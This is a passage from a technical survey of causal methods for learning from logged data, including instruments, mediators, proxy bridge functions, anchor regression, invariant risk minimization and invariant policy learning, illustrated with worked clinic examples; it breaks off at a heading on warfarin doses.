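The coin is unrelated to severity, so only the extra prescriptions can explain the difference in recovery. Heads leads to 20 more treated patients per 100 and three more recoveries, so the estimated effect of the drug is 0.03/0.2 = 0.15, which is correct. The share of patients who both received the drug and recovered is 22% after tails and 36% after heads, so the same method gives 0.14/0.2 = 0.70 as the recovery rate if everyone were treated.

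This works because the coin changes treatment equally often in both groups. If the reminder raised the probability of treatment by 0.3 for mild patients and 0.1 for severe ones, the estimated effect would be 0.125, because most of the extra patients treated would be mild cases, whom the drug helps less. If the drug helped everyone equally, the estimate wouldn't depend on whose treatment the coin changed.

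Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies every error by five. With 1,000 patients, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.16, compared with 0.03 in a trial that assigns the drug at random. Matching the trial's precision would take about 27 times as many patients. If the reminder also prompted doctors to give diet advice that raised the recovery rate by one percentage point, the estimate would be five points too high, however many patients the log contained.

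### Instruments over many steps

Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use instruments to learn a transition model. In one of their examples, mothers and doctors may choose to have a birth at a hospital with a high-level neonatal unit for reasons that nobody records. The proposed instrument is how much further a mother must travel to such a unit than to a low-level one. This extra distance influences the choice of hospital, but it is a valid instrument only if it has no other connection with the baby's health. It would be invalid if, for example, families who live near high-level units were healthier to begin with.

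Their model of the next state is

s′ = F(s, a) + e

where e is hidden noise, drawn afresh at each step, that also influenced the logged action. Regressing s′ on s and a gives a biased estimate of F. But the instrument z is unrelated to e, so for every value of z,

E[s′ | z] = E[F(s, a) | z]

Unlike in the Bellman regression discussed earlier, the current state and action can't serve as the instrument here.

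The algorithm first fits F while using a second function to find values of z at which the prediction errors don't average to zero. It then uses the fitted F and a known reward function to plan by value iteration, applying the Bellman equation backward from the last step.

Adding e to F means the hidden variable shifts the next state by the same amount whichever action is taken. In the clinic, this would require the drug to help mild and severe patients equally. Liao and colleagues note that earlier methods avoided the assumption but gave only bounds, and only for binary instruments or treatments. If e stays constant throughout a trajectory instead of changing at each step, subtracting one transition from the next cancels it.

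The instrument also has to take enough distinct values. A coin flip has two, so it gives only two equations of the form above and can determine at most two unknown coefficients of F, unless the analyst also conditions on the recorded state. Travel time takes many values and can determine more coefficients.

Leaving out a factor for the choice of features, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best value grows as

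H⁴d/(μ⁴ε²)

where H is the number of steps, d is the dimension of the state and μ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the instrument. Halving μ therefore takes 16 times as much data. Liao and colleagues also cite an optimal rate for a single equation of this kind that depends on only the inverse square of a similar measure, so a better algorithm or analysis might reduce the cost.

### A mediator

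Now suppose that there is no coin, but the clinic records whether each patient's inflammation falls within a week. It falls in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, regardless of severity, and the drug affects recovery only by reducing inflammation. A log consistent with the earlier one might look like this:

| Drug | Inflammation fell | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 375 | 67% |
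| Yes | No | 125 | 31% |
| No | Yes | 125 | 88% |
| No | No | 375 | 64% |

The effect of the drug on inflammation is unconfounded, so we can read it directly from the log. The effect of inflammation on recovery is confounded because treated patients are more often severely ill, but comparing patients with the same treatment removes this confounding. Half of all patients received the drug, so the recovery rate would be (0.67 + 0.88)/2 = 0.775 if inflammation fell in everyone and (0.31 + 0.64)/2 = 0.475 if it fell in nobody.

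Combining the two steps gives 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70 for treating everyone and 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.55 for treating nobody. This method, called the *front-door* adjustment, misses any benefit the drug has through other routes, and it can be biased if severity affects how readily inflammation falls.

If the confounder is memoryless, the same calculation within each recorded state gives the correct transition probabilities for the Bellman equation. This requires the log to contain, at every step, a mediator that carries the action's whole effect on both the reward and the next state.

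### Two imperfect tests

Suppose the clinic has two proxies for each patient's severity, test results Z and W. Each test identifies severity correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are unrelated to each other, to the doctor's decision and to recovery. Comparing only patients with the same two results gives an estimate of 0.64 for treating everyone, which is better than 0.58 but still too low, because patients with the same results can differ in severity.

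We can do better by using the tests in different roles. The 500 treated patients look like this:

| Test Z | Test W positive | Test W negative | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 260 | 80 | 178 |
| Negative | 80 | 80 | 112 |

We look for two numbers, h₊ for patients with a positive W and h₋ for those with a negative W, that add up to the right number of recoveries in each row:

260h₊ + 80h₋ = 178
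80h₊ + 80h₋ = 112

The solution is h₊ = 0.367 and h₋ = 1.033. Half of the 1,000 patients test positive on W, so the estimate for treating everyone is the average of the two, 0.70. The same steps for untreated patients give 0.55.

The function h is an *outcome bridge function*. Within each severity group, its average over the possible results of test W must equal the recovery rate, but its individual values needn't be probabilities. For treated severe patients, the average is 0.8 × 0.367 + 0.2 × 1.033 = 0.5, and for treated mild patients it is 0.9.

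The equations have a unique solution because the matrix with rows (260, 80) and (80, 80) is invertible. If Z were a coin flip, both rows would be (170, 80), leaving one equation for two unknowns. With continuous variables, the corresponding requirement is a *completeness condition*. One version requires that any function of the hidden variable that averages zero at every value of Z be zero itself. This condition restricts the probability distribution, unlike the Bellman completeness discussed earlier, which restricts a function class.

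An *action bridge function* does the same for propensity weights. If we knew severity, we would weight treated patients by 1.25 if severe and 5 if mild. We can instead weight them by 0 if Z is positive and 6.25 if Z is negative, which averages to 1.25 among severe patients and 5 among mild ones. The estimate is then 112 × 6.25/1,000 = 0.70.

### Using the past as a proxy

A log that covers many steps may already contain suitable proxies. If doctors act on a hidden state that persists from month to month, last month's and this month's observations both carry information about it. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, used this idea to prove what they believe is the first off-policy evaluation result for partially observed Markov decision processes. They express the target policy's value as a sum over observable trajectories,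 using matrices estimated from the log to correct for the hidden state.

The matrix of probabilities of this month's observation given last month's must be invertible for every action. If the hidden state and the observation each have two values, this holds when last month's observation helps to predict this month's. The condition fails if the hidden state is drawn afresh at every step, because the past then contains no information about it. Past observations can therefore help with persistent confounders, which the memoryless bounds can't handle.

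Estimating the inverse of a large matrix can require a lot of logged data. Tennenholtz and colleagues use smaller matrices by separating the recorded part of the state from the hidden part. If the recorded part has 1,000 values and the hidden part has two, they can work with 2 × 2 matrices instead of 1,000 × 1,000 ones. This requires additional observations that depend only on the hidden part.

Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to continuous observations with a sequence of bridge functions. The policy being evaluated can't take Z as an input, which limits the choice of proxies.

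| Proxy Z | Proxy W | What the policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| The previous observation | The current observation | The current observation |
| An observation k steps ago | The current observation | The last k steps |
| One part of the current observation | The other part | Everything except the parts used as Z |

A policy that uses more history needs an older observation as Z, which is usually less informative about the present. The third option avoids this problem if the two parts are independent given the hidden state. For example, a robot's log might include readings from an expensive sensor that won't be available when the policy is used, and these readings could serve as Z.

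With finitely many states, bridge functions exist for the first option if observations distinguish all the hidden states, even if only on average, and the current hidden state retains enough information about the previous one. Both are again conditions on the rank of matrices.

The estimator combines outcome and action bridges as double reinforcement learning combines Q-functions and weights, so errors in the two kinds of bridge multiply, and the product is small when both errors are small. Bennett and Kallus suggest that the estimator's variance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps if the bridge functions stay bounded. This seems too optimistic, because the estimator multiplies action bridges across steps, and their variance bound contains that product. In the clinic example, one such factor can be 6.25, so ten steps could produce a weight of about 90 million.

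Their first experiment had three hidden states, three time steps and observations that were wrong 20% of the time. As the number of trajectories increased from 200 to 10,000, their estimates approached the true values for all three target policies. A method that treated observations as states was clearly biased for two of the policies, although its estimates varied less. When observations were always correct, both methods converged to the true values, and the simpler method was still more precise.

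Evidence for learning policies this way is more limited. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that their offline method, which adjusts for proxies, achieved 65% higher reward under confounding, but they also designed the test environments.

### Pessimism with bridge functions

To learn a policy from a finite log, Lu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, combine proxies with the kind of pessimism that Xie and colleagues used for fully observed problems. For a policy π that uses only the current observation o, the outcome bridges satisfy

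E[hₜ(a, W) | a, Z] = E[π(a | o) · (r + γ Σ hₜ₊₁(a′, W′)) | a, Z]

where the sum is over the next actions a′, and W′ is the next step's proxy. This resembles the Bellman equation, but every variable in it is recorded. The value of π is the average of h₁(a, W), summed over a. The algorithm applies Xie and colleagues' procedure to sequences of bridge functions instead of Q-functions, and keeps those that violate these equations on the log by little more than the smallest achievable amount. A policy's score is again the lowest value that any remaining candidate gives it.

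Squaring the errors in the equations directly would cause the same bias as in the naive Bellman regression, so the algorithm uses test functions of a and Z to detect violations. With high probability, the remaining candidates include the true bridge functions, so the score is a valid lower bound apart from a small sampling error. If the function classes are rich enough, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most of the order of

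H · √(C · log(N)/n)

where n is the number of trajectories, N measures the size of the function and policy classes, and C measures how well the log covers the best policy. Pessimism and causal identification have separate roles in the proof. The bridge equations remove the bias from confounding, and pessimism, as before, means that the log has to cover only the best policy well.

Coverage now depends on the proxies as well as on the doctors' choices. C is the average squared value of the policy's action bridge function at the step where this average is largest. In the first-visit example, C would be 6.25 if the log included severity. With a test Z that is right 80% of the time, C is 12.5. With one that is right 55% of the time, C is about 354, and the bound requires 28 times as much data as with the better test, even though the doctors' behavior hasn't changed.

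This partial coverage is stricter than the single-policy coverage discussed earlier. The action bridge contains the inverse probability of every logged action, including actions the best policy never takes. In the clinic, half of C comes from untreated patients even if the policy treats everyone. Lu and colleagues also require every hidden state that any candidate policy could reach to have a nonzero probability of appearing in the log. They describe this as a regularity condition because the error bound doesn't depend on the size of the ratio for any policy but the best one.

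Their contribution is a theoretical guarantee. As stated, the method would be impractical for a large policy class because it builds a separate set of plausible bridge functions for every candidate policy.

### When completeness fails

Completeness conditions involve a variable nobody has recorded, so the data can't directly confirm them. An analyst can check whether the matrix relating Z to W is invertible, but that only shows that the two tests are related. Suppose both tests depend on age instead of severity, and age affects neither treatment nor recovery. The matrix is still invertible, but 58% of treated patients recover regardless of their test results. The solution is then h₊ = h₋ = 0.58, which is the confounded estimate.

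With continuous variables, even data that recorded the confounder couldn't establish whether completeness holds. Suppose the distribution of the hidden variable changes smoothly with Z. We could replace this relationship with one that is constant within each of finitely many small intervals of Z. Completeness would then fail, because finitely many equations can't determine every function of a continuous variable. For any fixed sample size, we can make the intervals so small that no test can reliably tell the two relationships apart. Researchers therefore have to justify completeness using knowledge of how the measurements work.

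Full completeness isn't always necessary. Bennett and Kallus assume only that both kinds of bridge function exist. The outcome equations may then have many solutions, but they all give the same policy value. For a single decision, the average of any solution h equals the average of the treated patients' outcomes weighted by the action bridge, which doesn't depend on h.

A test Z that is barely better than chance mainly increases the variance of the estimate. Suppose that, by chance, five more treated patients with a negative Z recover than expected. If Z is right 80% of the time, the estimated recovery rate from treating everyone rises from 0.70 to 0.73. It rises to 0.81 if Z is right 55% of the time, and to an impossible 1.18 if Z is right 51% of the time. Analysts can stabilize the solution by penalizing extreme bridge functions, but this introduces bias unless the true function is smooth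 enough.

If Z contains no information about severity, pessimism can still give a useful bound, provided W is informative. In the clinic, the two equations then reduce to one, 170h₊ + 80h₋ = 145. If we know that bridge values lie between 0 and 1.1, the solutions imply recovery rates between 0.43 and 0.72 for treating everyone. The lowest value is a valid lower bound, but more data won't raise it above 0.43. If W also misses part of the confounder, the candidates may not include a true bridge function, and even the lower bound can be wrong.

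## When do causality, invariance and robustness coincide in prediction?

An analyst can use an instrument, a mediator or a pair of proxies only if the log contains those variables. A log pooled from several hospitals usually also shows which hospital each record came from. Differences between hospitals can help separate causes from correlates, and they also indicate what kinds of change to guard against. The mathematics is clearest for prediction, where nobody chooses actions and we only want to predict an outcome Y from inputs X in a new environment.

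### Causes predict equally well in every hospital

Suppose X₁ measures a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y is the resulting organ damage and X₂ is a blood marker that rises with the damage. The causal graph is X₁ → Y → X₂, and in two hospitals

Y = X₁ + ε, X₂ = Y + η

All the variables average zero, and ε has a variance of 1 in both hospitals. Exposure has a variance of 1 in hospital A and 3 in hospital B. B's laboratory is also less precise, so η has a variance of 1 in A and 4 in B. The best linear predictions of Y are:

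| Inputs | Coefficients in A | Mean squared error in A | Coefficients in B | Mean squared error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 4 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 |

Only the regression on X₁, the cause, is the same in both hospitals. More generally, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that, in linear structural causal models, Y's direct causes predict it with the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. This is because the equation that produces Y never changes. Their main results assume that no hidden variable confounds Y and its causes.

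Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the observation that causes give invariant predictions to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Peters and colleagues reversed it and used invariance to look for causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments.
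2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported input is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with probability at least 95%, and when it does, the reported inputs must belong to it, since they are common to all passing subsets. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of subsets, but testing them all soon becomes slow because each extra input doubles that number.

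The method may identify few causes or none. If the two hospitals differed only in their laboratories, Y would have the same distribution in both, so the empty set of inputs would pass the test and the method would find no causes. The same happens whenever there is only one environment. Bühlmann describes a test on 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of normal yeast in one environment and 1,479 measurements of strains with one gene deleted in the other. The method found only eight causal links, but held-out experiments confirmed strong effects for six of them.

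### The worst case over all interventions

In both hospitals, the regression on X₁ alone is less accurate than the one that uses both inputs, but it does better when something interferes with X₂. If a faulty machine reports X₂ = 100 for every patient in hospital A, the mean squared error of the formula 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ rises to about 2,500, while that of the regression on X₁ alone stays at 1.

This illustrates a theorem that Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, take as their starting point. Among linear predictors, the causal coefficients minimize the worst expected squared error over all interventions on the inputs. To see why, let β contain the causal coefficients, with zeros for inputs that are not direct causes of Y. The error of any other linear predictor b is

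Y − bᵀX = ε + (β − b)ᵀX

If b = β, only ε remains, and interventions on the inputs don't affect it. If b differs from β, an intervention on X can make the last term arbitrarily large, so the worst-case error is infinite.

Causality, invariance and robustness therefore lead to the same predictor here. The argument also holds if hidden variables confound X and Y, as long as the interventions don't affect those variables. But it requires that interventions can change any input by any amount and never act on Y. If the changes are smaller, the causal predictor is less accurate than it could be, because it is designed for changes that won't happen.

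### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise. An *anchor* A is a variable, such as the hospital, that influences the others but that none of them influence. With R = Y − bᵀX for the prediction error, anchor regression chooses b to minimize

E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ · E[(E[R | A])²]

The first term measures how much the errors vary within each hospital. The second term, weighted by γ, measures how far each hospital's average error is from zero.

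If γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospital averages. If γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ goes to infinity, the method becomes two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable method. Two-stage least squares gives the causal coefficients if the anchors are valid instruments and there are enough of them.

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability and H is a hidden confounder:

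X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have a variance of 1, and the causal coefficient is 1. Suppose a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t. The mean squared error of the prediction bX is then

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)²

In the training data, the first three terms are the variation within hospitals and (1 − b)² is the variation between them. The anchor regression objective therefore equals the worst error over all shifts with t² ≤ γ. Its minimum is at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

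| γ | b | Error with no shift | Error with t = 1.8 | Error with t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Infinite (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift, but its error is lower than that of the γ = 5 coefficient only if the shift exceeds about 3.5.

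Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality for linear models with any number of variables, including models with feedback. The worst case covers all shifts v that satisfy

vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

where M describes how the anchors move each variable, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. In other words, the shifts go only in directions in which the observed environments already differ, and their squared size is at most γ times what the data show.

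The uncertainty sets in earlier sections were mostly balls around the logged distribution, and the analyst chose the distance and radius. In anchor regression, the observed differences between environments determine the set's shape. If the hospitals differ in their patients' average age but not in average blood pressure, and age doesn't affect blood pressure, the set contains shifts in age but not in blood pressure. A ball large enough to contain these shifts would also contain many other changes, and guarding against those would make the predictor more cautious. But anchor regression offers no extra protection against kinds of change that were absent from the training environments.

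To choose γ, Bühlmann suggests leaving out whole environments during training and picking the value with the lowest worst-case error on those environments. For Gaussian data, another option is γ = 3.84, which minimizes the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. Both rules assume that future environments will differ in roughly the way past ones did.

### Shifts in a hidden cause

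The guarantee for anchor regression still holds if the anchor acts directly on Y or on a hidden confounder, but the most robust predictor may then no longer be the causal one. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, give a medical example in which socioeconomic status A affects both current health X and later health Y. With some convenient numbers, the model is

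X = A + noise, Y = X + 2A + noise

with a variance of 1 for each noise term. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. But the error of the prediction 3X doesn't depend on A at all, because the two contributions of A cancel. If A has a variance of 9 in a new city, the mean squared error is 37 for the causal coefficient and 5 for 3X.

Invariance and robustness still lead to the same predictor in this case, but its coefficient is not the causal one. Someone who only wants to predict later health in other cities should use 3X, but deciding whether to treat patients in order to raise X requires the causal coefficient, because 3X would exaggerate the benefit threefold.

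Oberst and colleagues also consider the case where the log contains only a noisy proxy for A. Using the proxy as the anchor protects the predictor against a smaller set of shifts. If A has a variance of 1 and is recorded exactly, γ = 5 guards against shifts with an average square of up to 5. If half of the proxy's variance is noise, the limit falls to 3, and we usually can't tell from the log how noisy the proxy is. Two proxies with independent errors restore the original limit, much as two imperfect tests were enough to correct for severity in the clinic.

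### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression responds only to differences in averages. In the toxin example, both hospitals have the same averages, so it gives the same answer for every γ, the least-squares regression on the pooled data. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the idea to other differences with a method called DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients). It minimizes

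L_min(b) + γ · Σₑ ωₑ · (Lₑ(b) − L_min(b))

where Lₑ(b) is the mean squared error in environment e, L_min(b) is the smallest of these errors, and the weights ωₑ add up to one. With γ = 0, the method uses only the environment with the smallest error, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data.

In the toxin example with equal weights, DRIG's predictor is (1 − c)X₁ + cX₂, where c = 1/(2 + 1.5γ). The weight on the blood marker, c, is 0.5 for γ = 0, 0.29 for γ = 1 and 0.11 for γ = 5, and it approaches zero as γ grows. DRIG therefore moves toward the causal predictor, which anchor regression can't do here.

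Shen and colleagues prove that in linear models, DRIG guards against shifts in more directions than anchor regression whenever the environments differ in their variances. If the environments differ only in their averages, the two methods are identical. The basic version of DRIG requires a reference environment whose noise is no larger in any direction than the noise in the others. DRIG reaches the causal coefficients in the limit only under stronger assumptions about what the environments change.

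### Invariant risk minimization

All of these methods take a list of meaningful variables as given. But a photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes the label "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes training a neural network to learn suitable variables. In one of the paper's examples, cows appear on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The background is a good predictor of the label in both countries, but its relation to the label varies, so the network is meant to ignore it.

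They explain the idea with a numerical example that has the same arrows as the toxin example, X₁ → Y → X₂. Here X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The noise in X₂ always has a variance of 1. The regression coefficients are:

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

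Again, only the coefficient of the cause stays the same. But invariant causal prediction rejects X₁ because its error variance doubles from 10 to 20. Minimizing the larger of the two environments' errors doesn't help either, because no linear predictor has a smaller error when σ² = 20 than when σ² = 10. This method therefore returns the regression for σ² = 20, which relies almost entirely on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimizing the worst training error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors.

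*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) imposes a weaker condition than invariant causal prediction. It requires a representation Φ(X) for which the same final predictor w is optimal in every environment. For squared error, this means that the average of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment, though the spread around that average may differ. IRM chooses the representation with the lowest total error among those that meet this condition.

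That problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Φ now stands for the whole predictor and λ is the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if multiplying every prediction by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss. In the numerical example, only two linear predictors have zero slope in both environments. One is X₁, and the other predicts zero for everyone. X₁ has the lower error, so a strong enough penalty leads to the causal predictor.

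Whether this is the better choice depends on which changes we expect. X₂ depends on Y in the same way in both training environments. If only σ² changed, rising to 1,000, predicting Y from X₁ would have a mean squared error of 1,000, while using X₂ as the prediction would have an error of 1. DRIG gives X₂ more weight as γ grows because it guards against larger versions of the changes in the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues choose X₁ because they also want protection against arbitrary changes to X₂, such as setting it to a million.

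### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and d others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies across environments. When the inputs are linear functions of these features, the representation is linear and the data are unlimited, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more than d training environments.

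Suppose two environmental features describe the background. In one training environment, their averages are 3 and 1 for cows and −3 and −1 for camels. In the other, they are 1 and 3 for cows and −1 and −3 for camels. Each feature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the two features averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments, so it appears to have a stable relation to the label.

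If a predictor that uses only the animal's shape classifies 84% of pictures correctly, adding this sum raises its accuracy to 99.9% in both environments, so IRM selects the predictor that uses the sum. But in a new environment where both averages are −2 for cows and 2 for camels, that predictor is right only 1% of the time. A third training environment in which the sum had a different average would have shown that the sum is unreliable. Real photographs may have thousands of environmental features, but few datasets come from thousands of environments.

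With nonlinear representations, even more environments than features may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features elsewhere. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of features d, so when d is large the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. But in environments far enough from the training ones, it makes nearly the same predictions as ordinary training, and it can be wrong more than 97% of the time if the environmental correlations reverse. They conclude that the training environments must roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training could be expected to do as well. The theorem shows that the objective doesn't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't show that a neural network trained in practice would learn it.

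Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show a large gap between the full IRM problem and its practical version, IRMv1. On very simple problems modeled on IRM's original examples, IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance and do worse in new environments than ordinary training, even with unlimited data. Small samples make the problem worse.

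### What happens in tests

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, compared many methods of this kind on the same image benchmarks. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialized methods.

IRM can still help when a dataset has one strong misleading feature, but the results depend on how it is optimized. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares methods on two colored-digit tests by their logarithmic loss in new environments. The reference predictor in the table is the ideal target for these methods.

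| Method | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, first optimization method | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, second optimization method | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| The paper's alternative, second optimization method | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Reference predictor | 0.58 | 0.24 |

A predictor that gives both classes a probability of one half always has a loss of 0.69. With the first optimization method, IRMv1 had this loss in the training environments too, so it probably produced a predictor that doesn't use the picture, which makes it invariant but useless.

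Later methods require different quantities to stay the same across environments. Risk extrapolation, for example, penalizes differences in average error between environments. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as more stable in practice than IRM. But it can favor the wrong variable when the noise in Y changes. In the example with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20, while the regression that relies mostly on X₂ has errors of 0.93 and 0.95, so the penalty favors X₂.

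In recent theory, invariant prediction still depends on the choice of environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a misleading feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary the right factors. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) combines an IRM penalty with doubly robust estimation. It proves that the learned model approaches the best invariant model in its class, with an extra error term from enforcing invariance. The proof assumes that the penalty captures the causal invariance, and this assumption fails in the examples with too few environments.

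## Can a policy that holds across environments be learned from logged data?

In a new hospital, a predictor that relies on an unstable variable makes wrong forecasts, and a policy that relies on one gives patients the wrong treatment. Finding a stable policy is also harder than finding a stable predictor, because the log contains only the results of treatments that doctors chose, and their choices may have depended on the unstable variable.

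### A marker that means different things in different hospitals

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for single decisions. In its *multi-environment contextual bandit*, each patient comes from an environment, such as a hospital. The policy chooses an action based on the recorded features, but the reward may also depend on unrecorded ones. Environments can differ in how common the features are and how they relate to one another, but the same rule determines the reward from the features and the action in every environment. The aim is to maximize expected reward in the worst environment, which may be one that contributed no data.

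Suppose a clinic chooses between a tablet and an injection, each of which cures 60% of patients on average. The tablet's cure rate is 20 points higher in carriers of a certain gene and 20 points lower in everyone else. It is also 10 points higher in patients with good kidneys and 10 points lower in patients with poor kidneys. For the injection, these differences are reversed. Half of the patients carry the gene, and half, independently, have good kidneys. Nobody records the gene, but the log contains a blood marker that matches it in 90% of patients at hospital 1 and 80% at hospital 2.

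An algorithm trained on the pooled logs chooses treatments based on the marker, even if kidney function is also an input, because the marker shifts the expected cure rate by 14 points and kidney function shifts it by only 10. The table compares this policy with one that uses kidney function alone.

| Patients whose marker matches the gene | Cured, policy based on marker | Cured, policy based on kidneys |
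|---|---|---|
| 90% (hospital 1) | 76% | 70% |
| 80% (hospital 2) | 72% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 20% | 48% | 70% |

A set of recorded features is *invariant* if, under any policy that uses only those features, the distribution of the reward given those features is the same in every environment. An *invariant policy* uses only an invariant set. Kidney function is invariant here, but the marker is not, because the tablet cures 76% of marker-positive patients at hospital 1 and 72% at hospital 2.

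If the clinic records the gene, the best policy chooses treatments by the gene and cures 80% of patients in every environment, and the marker adds nothing. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove more generally that, without hidden variables, ordinary policy learning on pooled data with all the features maximizes the worst-case reward. Their proof assumes that every combination of recorded features can occur in every environment, so the policy never has to extrapolate.

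The hidden gene connects the marker to the outcome, but unlike the hidden confounders discussed earlier, it influenced the doctors only through features in the log. Comparing treatments among patients with the same recorded features is therefore valid within each hospital, and the only question is whether the comparison holds elsewhere.

### Testing invariance on other people's decisions

Suppose the doctors gave the tablet to 80% of marker-positive patients and 20% of the others. Among patients with good kidneys, 69.6% then recover at hospital 1 and 67.2% at hospital 2. The rates differ because the doctors followed the marker, which is more informative at hospital 1. This makes kidney function look unstable, although it isn't.

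The test therefore has to simulate a policy that uses only the features being tested. The algorithm draws a smaller sample from each hospital's log, favoring records of treatments that policy would have chosen more often than the doctors did. It then fits one reward model to the combined samples and checks whether the average prediction error is the same in every environment. For example, if the policy gives everyone the tablet, 70% of patients with good kidneys recover in both hospitals' samples. Testing one policy per set of features is enough because, under the paper's assumptions, a set that is invariant for one such policy is invariant for all of them.

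The full algorithm tests every subset of the features, learns the best policy for each subset that passes, and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. In the example, the empty set also passes, but a policy that ignores all features cures only 60% of patients. Because the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of features, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest discarding unpredictive features first or searching greedily.

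The test is weak on small logs because a set passes unless the data contradict it. Distinguishing 76% from 72% at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 1,900 marker-positive patients on the tablet at each hospital. With fewer patients, the marker will often pass. The algorithm ranks the sets that pass by their reward in the training hospitals, so it will then favor the marker.

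The test depended on sample size in the same way in simulations with 1,000 to 81,000 observations. It nearly always accepted the one invariant set, and it rejected the others more often with more data. For the same total number of observations, it detected instability more reliably when the observations came from more environments.

### When is the invariant policy the most robust one?

If the analyst knows which sets are invariant, the invariant policy that performs best in the training environments does at least as well in every environment as giving everyone the single treatment that is best there. Under further assumptions, no policy, invariant or not, has a higher worst-case reward.

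The main extra assumption is that for every environment there is another with the same distribution of recorded features, in which the unstable features contain no information about the hidden variables. The third row of the table is such an environment. The marker is useless there, so no policy can cure more than 70% of patients, and no policy's worst case can be above 70%. The policy based on kidney function reaches that figure everywhere. (The theorem also requires every hidden variable to affect the reward directly, which ensures that the training data identify the best invariant set.)

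If the marker matched the gene in at least 80% of patients at every possible hospital, the policy based on the marker would be better everywhere. So invariance is the right aim only if the marker could become useless, just as the causal predictor in the previous section was best only against unlimited changes.

Learning from data also requires assuming that whatever is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. If the marker matched the gene in 85% of patients at both hospitals, it would pass the test no matter how many patients were in the log. The resulting policy would cure 74% of patients in training and 48% in the last environment in the table.

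### Warfarin doses

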